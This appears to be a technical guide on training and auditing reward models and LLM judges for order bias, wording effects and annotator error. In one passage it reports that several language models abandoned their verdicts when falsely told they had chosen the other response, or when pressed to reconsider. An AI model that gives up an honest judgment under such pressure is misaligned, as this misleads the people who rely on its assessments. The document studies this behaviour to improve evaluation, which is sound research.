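| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

With the same training time, swapped copies made the judge more consistent than balanced orders did on JudgeBench, less consistent on ReasoningJudgeBench, and slightly less accurate on both. Swapped copies therefore had no clear advantage over balanced orders unless the team trained for twice as long.

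EIS-GRPO did best on every measure and took no longer than the balanced method. It led by only 17 pairs on JudgeBench, but it also led on the larger test set. The result seems sensitive to the settings. With 24 verdicts per pair instead of 32, consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench was eight points lower, at 72.5%, while with 64 it was 80.0%, no higher than with 32. Variation between training runs may partly explain this pattern.

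The training also lowered the judge's score on HHH, a benchmark outside reasoning problems, from 83.3 to 77.8. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to specializing a strong general judge in reasoning. When they started from a weaker model, the HHH score rose from 72.4 to 76.5. A team that wants a judge of moral advice should train and test it on moral advice, because a judge that is consistent on mathematics may not do well there.

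In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) directly reward a model for choosing the same response in both orders. Their method, PA-GRPO, pairs each verdict in one order with a verdict in the other. Each verdict gains a point if the two agree and loses a point if they don't. It also gains or loses a point for accuracy. Training then compares each verdict's total with the average across both orders. For pairwise judging, they trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a crowdsourced platform for comparing language models in pairs.

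They tested the parts of the method separately on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the results on MT-Bench:

| Training | Accuracy | Consistent | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.7% | 80.6% | 65.4% |
| With the agreement reward | 75.2% | 83.1% | 66.5% |
| With the average across both orders | 76.6% | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| With both (PA-GRPO) | 77.6% | 88.0% | 71.7% |

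The agreement reward alone made the judge more consistent but slightly less accurate. The two parts worked better together than either did separately. The advantage was smaller on a stronger 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where PA-GRPO raised consistency from 90.6% to 91.6% and accuracy from 81.0% to 81.4%.

A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. On JudgeBench, PA-GRPO raised the same Qwen model's consistency from 74.2% to 75.2%, but the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders fell from 45.1% to 43.4%, so the share it judged wrongly in both orders rose from 29.1% to 31.8%. An agreement reward is the same whether a consistent verdict is right or wrong, so a judge that always chose the longer response would earn the full reward on every pair.

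The agreement reward also exaggerates weak preferences. Suppose a judge has no order effect and chooses A with probability p in both orders. As in an unchanged repeat, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average agreement reward is

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

If 62% of people prefer A and the judge also chooses A 62% of the time, its average reward is only 0.06. If it always chooses A, its reward is 1. The reward therefore penalizes the judge for reproducing the split in people's opinions, even when order has no influence. A consistency filter has a similar effect on labels because it also treats chance disagreement as an error.

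Rewarding accuracy alone also has this problem. If 62% of labels favor A, a judge gets the most reward by always choosing A. These methods train a judge to pick the majority's choice, not to estimate how strongly people prefer it. If the team needs preference strengths, it should train the joint model to predict the share of annotators who chose each response.

### Averaging the two orders when the model is in use

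The team can also correct for order after training by running each pair through the model twice and calculating

S(A,B) = ½[s(A,B) − s(B,A)].

The minus sign is there because s(B,A) is the log-odds for B. Swapping the responses changes only the sign of the result, so S(B,A) = −S(A,B). This property, called antisymmetry, holds whatever the model has learned, so two identical responses always score zero.

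Suppose s(A,B) is the model's log-odds that A is better than B when A comes first, and d is what those log-odds would be without a position effect. If the model adds the same amount c to the log-odds of whichever response comes first, then s(A,B) = d + c and s(B,A) = −d + c. Averaging s(A,B) with −s(B,A) gives d, so the position effect cancels. If the model adds c₁ when A comes first and c₂ when B does, the average is d + (c₁ − c₂)/2, so half the difference between them remains. Averaging therefore guarantees the same preference in both orders, but that preference may still be inaccurate.

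In the working model, averaging can recover the preference strength more accurately than swap augmentation. Suppose annotators saw both orders equally often, the training file kept those orders, and d = 0.5 and δ = 1.5. The joint model learns s(A,B) = 2 and s(B,A) = 1, and averaging over the two orders gives ½(2 − 1) = 0.5, the true preference strength. With swapped copies, the model would learn only 0.30 in both orders, like a scalar model trained on balanced labels.

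To get this benefit, the team has to keep the original display orders in the training file and always run the model in both orders. If annotators always saw A first, the model has no data on the other order, and the average over both orders could be badly wrong. Training on swapped copies is safer if someone might later run the model in only one order to save compute.

A third option is to replace s with S in the training penalty. The model then processes both orders at every training step, which makes swapped copies as redundant as they are for a scalar model. The shrinkage remains because a single value of S has to fit the labels from both orders, but the team can add δ to the penalty and estimate it separately, as it would for a scalar model.

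Some systems average verdicts instead of log-odds. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, built Rubric-ARM, in which one model writes criteria for a prompt and another judges two responses against them. They randomized the order of the responses while training the judge and report that this greatly reduced position bias. They still ran the judge in both orders when using it to train a language model.

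During training, Rubric-ARM compares each new response with one reference response to the same prompt. The new response earns half a point for each order in which it wins, so its reward is 0, ½ or 1. The judge uses the same criteria in both orders, so a change of criteria can't be mistaken for an order effect. Comparing four new responses with a single reference takes eight passes through the judge, while comparing them all with each other would take twelve.

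Averaging verdicts discards how strongly the judge preferred each response. If the log-odds for the first response are s(A,B) = 2 and s(B,A) = 1, the first response wins both times, so A gets half a point and the result looks like a draw. Averaging the log-odds for A, which are 2 and −1, gives 0.5 in favor of A. The team can do this if it can see the probability the judge assigns to each answer. If not, it can estimate the probabilities by running the judge several times in each order.

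Treating a disagreement between orders as a tie loses the same information. Zhu and colleagues report that two earlier evaluation projects, MT-Bench and PandaLM, did this, and call it a compromise that doubles the time needed without making the judge itself more reliable. Ties would be especially common on close moral questions, where a tie wouldn't show that people have no preference.

Rubric-ARM's developers also used the judge to select training pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward score. They kept only the pairs for which the judge chose the same response in both orders. This consistency filter, applied to labels produced by a model, also removes close comparisons.

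### The test every joint model should pass

Before using a joint model, the team should run it in both orders on human-labeled pairs that it did not train on. Everything else in the input should stay the same. The team should then report:

- accuracy when the preferred response comes first
- accuracy when the preferred response comes second
- the share of pairs on which the model chooses the same response in both orders
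- the share on which it is correct in both orders

Average accuracy alone can hide a severe order effect. Before any additional training, the Llama model tested by Zheng and colleagues had an accuracy of 59.6% on MT-Bench over both orders, but it chose the same response in both orders on only 25.2% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. It was correct in both orders on 22.2% of pairs. If all its inconsistent verdicts favored the same position, its accuracy was 97% when the better response was in that position and 22% when it was in the other.

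Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering raised its consistency to 68.2% without any training. Having JudgeLM write its explanation first raised its consistency only from 73.45% to 74.39%. A team should therefore test the exact instructions and answer format it plans to use.

The difference between the two accuracy figures shows whether the model favors one slot overall. It equals the share of pairs on which the model picks the first slot both times minus the share on which it picks the second slot both times. If the model picks the same slot both times on 200 of 1,000 test pairs, a difference of more than about 2.8 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

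A small difference between the share of verdicts favoring the first slot and the share favoring the second doesn't rule out order bias, because opposite errors can cancel. When JudgeLM wrote its explanation before its verdict, this difference fell from 13.11 points to 4.50. But the total share of inconsistent verdicts barely changed, because the model favored the second slot more often on other pairs.

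If the model's wording is partly random, the team also needs some unchanged repeats as a baseline, as in the pilot. The team should report close calls separately from strong preferences.

The names of the responses need to be checked separately from their positions. If the response called "A" always comes first, swapping the responses changes both the name and the position of each one. Zheng and colleagues changed the names and positions separately after training with PA-GRPO. On JudgeBench, the Llama model was consistent on 79.0% of pairs when only the names changed, but on 45.5% when only the positions changed. On PreferenceBench, it was consistent on 87.2% of pairs when both changed together, as in training, but on only 62.8% when the names changed alone and 66.9% when the positions changed alone, so training had made it robust mainly to the combined change.

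The team should run these checks before averaging the two orders, because the averaged score passes automatically. A scalar model also passes automatically. Passing doesn't show that the labels were right or that a model is insensitive to the wording of the prompt.

The test labels must also come from annotators who saw both orders. Suppose people slightly prefer B, so that d = −0.2 for A, and δ = 0.4. If annotators always see A first, 55% choose A, and a joint model trained on their labels with swapped copies will favor A in both orders. It will be perfectly consistent and will agree with 55% of test labels collected with A first, but with only 45% of those collected in both orders.

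## Checking for errors that survive every remedy

A team can balance the response orders, use several wordings and discard inconsistent judgments, and still train its reward model on errors. These remedies work by comparing judgments that differ in order, wording or time. If an error affects all the judgments in the same way, the comparison doesn't reveal it.

| Error | Why the remedies miss it |
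|---|---|
| Every wording favors the same response | Averaging leaves the shared lean in place |
| Annotators favor longer or more confident answers | A response keeps its length and tone in both orders and under every wording |
| Annotators understand "harmful" or "helpful" differently | Each annotator applies their own meaning consistently |
| Stress or fatigue changes which answers annotators favor | Repeats within a session may catch the annotator in the same state |
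| The annotators differ from the people the chatbot will advise | People outside the pool supply no judgments to compare |

### Where the remaining errors come from

The question that annotators answer can introduce a bias that all the wordings share. Three versions of the plagiarism scenario may describe the friend differently, but the annotator picks the better response each time. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* had ten open reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to a one-word question. When the question asked for the best thing ever, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. The paper suggests that asking raters only for the better response may make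 reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. This is a conjecture, because the study didn't compare models trained on choices of the better response with models trained on choices of the worse one.

A preference for long answers also survives counterbalancing, because a response has the same length in either position. Suppose people have no preference between the advice in two responses, but one is longer, and the extra length adds 0.5 to its log-odds of being chosen. The longer response wins 62% of the time in each order. If the team then keeps only the pairs on which both orders agree, it wins 73% of those, because the filter doubles the log-odds whatever their source.

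It is unclear how strong this taste is. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government platform for comparing chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or more conversational answers may win even when the information is no better, and that users may favor a model that answers faster. Neither warning is a measured result. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) measured length and found that chosen responses were only slightly longer on average than rejected ones.

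Even a mild preference can matter, because reward models may exaggerate it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often people and reward models preferred responses altered to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more structured or fuller of jargon. The mismatch between the two was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, and about 15% for structure. Better labels alone may not fix a preference that training exaggerates. A team can test for such a preference by scoring a short and a long version of the same advice with the reward model.

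Ghafouri and colleagues recommend two ways to find differences in what annotators mean by "helpful". The first is interviews about how annotators interpret the criteria. The second is differential item functioning analysis, which looks for items that work differently in different groups even when the groups' members are otherwise comparable.

An annotator's state can also bias the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* treats each label as a judgment made in some state, so the reward model learns an average over annotators' states. If those states vary around a stable preference, they add noise that more labels can reduce. But a shift in the whole distribution of states remains after averaging, even when annotators work independently.

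Suppose 55% of annotators would normally favor reporting the friend, but only 40% would under strain. If 60% of the labels come from people under strain, the share for reporting falls to 46%, and the majority no longer favors it. The paper offers this mechanism as a hypothesis and does not measure an effect. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing responses. A team can look for a shift by logging breaks, workload and time on task, but if everyone works under the same strain throughout, the dataset will have no labels made under less strain for comparison.

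A large dataset can also come from a small pool of annotators. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, had 12 students and researchers at universities in the United States, Canada and China make a total of 18,576 judgments about where to place advertisements in chatbot answers. More judgments from the same 12 people couldn't show what other users want.

### Why a written reason doesn't verify a label

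*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether asking annotators to justify their choices catches bad labels. It used choice blindness, a method from psychology in which researchers secretly replace what someone chose and see whether the person notices.

Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, with the positions randomized. After some choices, workers were shown one response on a new page, told it was the one they had selected, and asked why. On four trials per worker, it was the response they had rejected. Workers failed to notice the swap on 182 of these 200 trials, or 91% (95% confidence interval from 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps.

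In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The worker chose an answer about the planet Venus but then saw the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The worker praised this second answer as "specific and accurate".

Wu then used language models to classify all 200 written reasons, without telling them which exchanges the workers had noticed.

| What the reason described | Trials |
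|---|---|
| The worker said this was not their choice | 18 (9.0%) |
| Content from the response they had originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Content from the response on the screen | 42 (21.0%) |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 (35.5%) |

The 21% figure, rather than the 91% figure, is the clearest evidence that people defended a choice they hadn't made. In another 34.5% of trials, the reason still matched the original choice, so some trace of that choice remained. But an auditor couldn't safely use the reasons to verify the labels, because reasons given in the unnoticed trials were about the same length and speed as genuine ones, and more than a third of all the reasons would have fitted either response.

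The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. It also made the exchange hard to notice, because the page showed only one response and no letter identifying it. People might notice more exchanges in labeling tools that keep both responses on screen. They may also notice more often when they care about the question. Wu cites earlier experiments on moral attitudes in which participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes at the time.

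These results complicate the earlier suggestion that a team ask annotators to explain their choices in order to learn what they mean by "helpful". The team would do better to ask annotators for their criteria before showing them the responses. Wu proposes having annotators state their criteria before choosing, but did not test this.

Wu found related problems in language models by asking fifteen of them to judge 200 pairs and then calmly telling each model that it had preferred the other response. Nine accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. When the models initially gave a choice without reasons, four accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Among the thirteen models with a valid test of explicit pressure to reconsider, the median model gave up its choice 91.4%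 of the time.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how many wrong labels a reward model's training data can contain before its performance noticeably declines. He swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of the 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. He trained DeBERTa models with 86 million parameters and Gemma models with 2 billion.

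The reward margin is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. DeBERTa's margin fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma's when 32.6% were. Accuracy changed much less, as the DeBERTa results show.

| Training labels exchanged | Fall in test accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
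| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

The formulas for pairwise labels explain most of this pattern. If a share q of labels favors A and the team exchanges a random share ε of them, the new share is

½ + (1 − 2ε)(q − ½).

As long as ε, the share of labels exchanged, is below 50%, most labels still favor the same option. If A's log-odds are 1, they fall to 0.78 with 10% of labels exchanged and to 0.37 with 30%, but the model should still choose A. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it doesn't show that the gap between the scores has shrunk.

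According to this formula, the gap halves at 25% for close calls and earlier for strong preferences. That fits DeBERTa but not Gemma, so the formula is incomplete. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more errors. Retraining the model, rather than the wrong labels, could have caused some of the changed choices in the table.

Errors on close pairs did the most damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, DeBERTa's choice changed on 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when he reversed the 30% with the largest margins. Order and wording also change labels mainly on close pairs, so this result is more relevant to them than the result for random errors. But it is an extreme case, because he reversed every label in the group and an order effect would reverse only some.

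Wrong labels also gave length more influence on scores. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them exchanged. With half exchanged, the labels carried no information about preferences, but the rank correlation between length and score was 0.39.

Wu tested the effect on a chatbot's answers by generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selecting the response each reward model scored highest, and scoring these selections with the model trained on the original labels. The selections of the model trained on 50% exchanged labels were no better than random. However, that model's own scores for its selections kept rising as the number of available responses increased.

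### Why reliability and held-out accuracy miss a shared bias

Labels are reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. The results of Ai and colleagues show how much reliability and validity can differ. Their annotators compared four positions for the same advertisement, ranging from before the answer to after it. The researchers randomly split the 258 conversations into halves 100 times, each time estimating a preference score for each position in both halves and correlating the two sets of scores.

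For overall preference, the reliability was 0.975 when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label and 0.966 when it did not. Without the standard correction for using only half of the data, these figures would be about 0.95 and 0.93. Each correlation also compares only four numbers, so one clearly unpopular position can raise it.

More importantly, both halves contained judgments from the same 12 people. If they all have a taste that other users don't share, that taste appears in both halves and raises the correlation. Ai and colleagues claim only that the aggregate preferences are reproducible under resampling, which is a fair reading of the result.

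The "sponsored" label also changed where annotators preferred the advertisement, from late in the answer without the label to the end with it. A team that collected only one version would have seen excellent reliability and no sign that the other version gave a different result. Answers to the benchmark's question about clicking had a reliability of 0.985 with the label, but they recorded which advertisement people said they would click, not what they clicked.

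A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that across many scenarios, people's true preferences and a bias shared by all annotators are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, and that chance adds a variance of 0.1 to the estimate from each half of the labels. The correlation between the halves is 2/2.1, or 0.95, and the corrected reliability of the full estimate is 0.98. But the correlation between the full estimate and the true preferences is only 0.70.

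Held-out accuracy has the same weakness. In the earlier example, every wording leaned toward reporting, and 57% of the labels favored it even though people slightly preferred talking to the friend. If the team sets aside some of those labels as a test, a reward model that favors reporting agrees with 57% of them and beats a model that correctly favors talking, which agrees with only 43%. Random errors in fewer than half of the test labels would move both scores closer to 50% without changing which model did better.

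### Testing the trained model under new wordings

A wording audit tests whether a reward model's preference between two fixed responses changes when the scenario is described differently. The new descriptions must not appear in the training data, because a model trained on preferences averaged over three wordings may have learned to ignore only the differences among those three.

Zhaofeng Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published test in *reWordBench* (this is not the Wenbin Wu of the choice-blindness study). They used a language model to paraphrase prompts and responses from RewardBench, then measured how far reward models' accuracy fell. They also tried to make a reward model more robust, either by adding paraphrased responses to the training data or by penalizing the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently.

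| RewardBench category | Drop with ordinary training | Drop with paraphrases added | Drop with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 points | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Chat-Hard | 6.6 points | 6.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety | 11.8 points | 2.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Reasoning | 4.9 points | 4.9 points | 5.5 points |

The largest drop with ordinary training was in the safety category, which tests whether models prefer a refusal when a request is harmful. The model changed its choice more often than the drop indicates, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong. Both methods greatly reduced the safety drop, but accuracy on the original safety items fell from 84.6% to 79.8% with added paraphrases and to 78.9% with the penalty.

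Both the scenarios and the responses were paraphrased in the benchmark, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the scenario's wording. Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrased responses because paraphrasing prompts worked less well in preliminary experiments. A moral dataset with several wordings of each prompt would need its own test.

An audit also needs cases in which the preference should change, because a reward model that ignored the prompt would never reverse its preference and would look perfectly robust. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built such cases from similar prompts with different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. Reward models based on an early 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored the right answer above the answer to the other prompt only 53.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. People did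 so 82.8% of the time, although this figure comes from the researchers' own majority votes on 100 items.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether the models scored a response higher with its own prompt than with the similar one, which happened 49.4% of the time. This result is less surprising, because Bradley-Terry training only compares responses to the same prompt. For the same reason, a wording audit should compare the gap between two responses' scores across wordings, rather than each response's score separately.

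The audit has six steps:

1. Ask people who didn't write the training wordings, and who disagree about the moral question, to write new ones. Check them with independent readers as before.
2. Score the same two responses under each wording and record the gap. For a joint reward model, average over both orders.
3. Count the scenarios in which the preferred response changes between wordings.
4. Compare the size and direction of the gaps, including where the preferred response stays the same.
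5. Repeat the test with a trivial edit, which should change nothing, and with a new fact, which should change the preference.
6. Collect new labels on the same wordings from different groups of people, and compare each group with the model.

### The audit applied to the plagiarism question

All the numbers in this example are invented. The team trained a scalar reward model on the strict, lenient and plain versions of the plagiarism scenario, using the average share as the target. Under those versions, the gap in favor of reporting is 0.45, 0.35 and 0.40, so the model appears to ignore wording. The team then tests three new versions with the same facts:

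- **Harsh:** "Everyone else in my class wrote their own essay. My close friend, who trusts me, lifted two of her ten paragraphs from a website without credit. She wrote the rest. Should I report it?"
- **Sympathetic:** "My close friend trusts me. She wrote eight of her essay's ten paragraphs and borrowed the rest from a website without credit. Everyone else in my class wrote their own. Should I report it?"
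- **Neutral:** "My close friend's essay has ten paragraphs. She wrote eight, and two come from a website without credit. She trusts me. Everyone else in my class wrote their own essay. Should I report it?"

It also asks 300 students and 300 teachers to judge each version, with balanced orders and a different group of people for each.

| New version | Reward model's gap | Students who favor reporting | Teachers who favor reporting |
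|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1.1 | 56% | 77% |
| Sympathetic | −0.3 | 34% | 73% |
| Neutral | 0.4 | 45% | 75% |

The average gap is still 0.4, but the model now recommends talking to the friend under the sympathetic version. Its gap changes by 1.4 between the harsh and sympathetic versions, while the students' log-odds change by 0.9 and the teachers' by 0.2. The model therefore reacts more strongly to these wordings than either group does. The annotators' reactions can't explain the whole effect, so the team should change how it trains the model, for example by adding more wordings.

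The comparison by group also shows that the model's gap under the neutral version matches an equal mix of students and teachers, 60% of whom favor reporting, but doesn't match either group alone. If the original pool had contained nine students for every teacher, only 48% would have favored reporting, and the model would probably have recommended talking to the friend. Held-out labels from that pool would have supported that recommendation.

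Changing "class" to "course" moves the gap by only 0.1, so a change of 1.4 is much larger than a trivial edit produces. Adding that the teacher had allowed uncredited website text in this draft lowers the neutral gap from 0.4 to −1.2, so the model responds to relevant facts.

One scenario isn't enough to judge a model. Suppose the team audits 200 scenarios and the preferred response changes in 8 of them under the training wordings and in 46 under the new ones. If the harsher wording shifts the preference toward the stricter advice in 38 of those 46, the model has learned a general wording effect. If the direction varies, the model may just be sensitive to small changes in text.

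Finding few reversals wouldn't prove that the model's preference is right. The new versions could all be biased in the same direction, and a model with a gap of 0.4 under every wording would pass the check even if most people preferred talking to the friend.

### Whether there is a preference to recover

The working model assumes that people have an underlying preference strength d. Some psychologists argue that on unfamiliar or difficult questions, people construct a preference when asked. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist John Zaller, who held that people carry many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. On this view, the strict wording would bring fairness to mind and the lenient wording loyalty, and there would be no existing judgment for either to distort.

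On this view, averaging over wordings may produce a preference that nobody holds. Suppose someone favors reporting 90% of the time under a strict wording and 10% of the time under a lenient one. The average is 50%, which looks like indifference, although this person leans strongly under each wording. If the team adds a second strict wording with the same effect, the average rises to 63%. The average depends on the team's choice of wordings as much as on the person.

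The reply is that a stable tendency is still worth learning. Someone who favors reporting under eight of ten varied wordings differs from someone who does so under two, even if neither had a view beforehand. Users will also ask a chatbot the question in many wordings, so a tendency across them is a better guide than the answer to any one wording. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a weak preference can be defensible, but not when the person has no view at all or when the answers follow surface wording or presentation order.

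The two sides make different predictions. If people have stable tendencies, a person's average answer over one set of wordings should predict their average over a second set by other writers, both at the time and weeks later. It should also predict their answers to related questions and what they do in similar situations. If people mostly construct their answers when asked, the averages should depend heavily on who wrote the wordings, and people who see two versions side by side may not find one answer they endorse for both.

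The construction view also predicts that the first wording can have a lasting effect. Wu cites experiments in which people who unknowingly accepted a swapped face as their own choice later favored that face, and others in which reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. If labeling works the same way, annotators who first read the strict version should still lean toward reporting when they read a neutral version a week later.

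Existing studies don't settle the question for preference labels. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people usually gave the same answer to a controversial pair over two weeks, but the description of the patients didn't change. They could have held a stable preference, or the same cues could have led them to construct the same answer each time. A direct test would give the same annotators two independently written sets of wordings, several weeks apart, and compare each person's averages on the two sets. The result may differ between types of dilemma, so the team should report it separately for each type.
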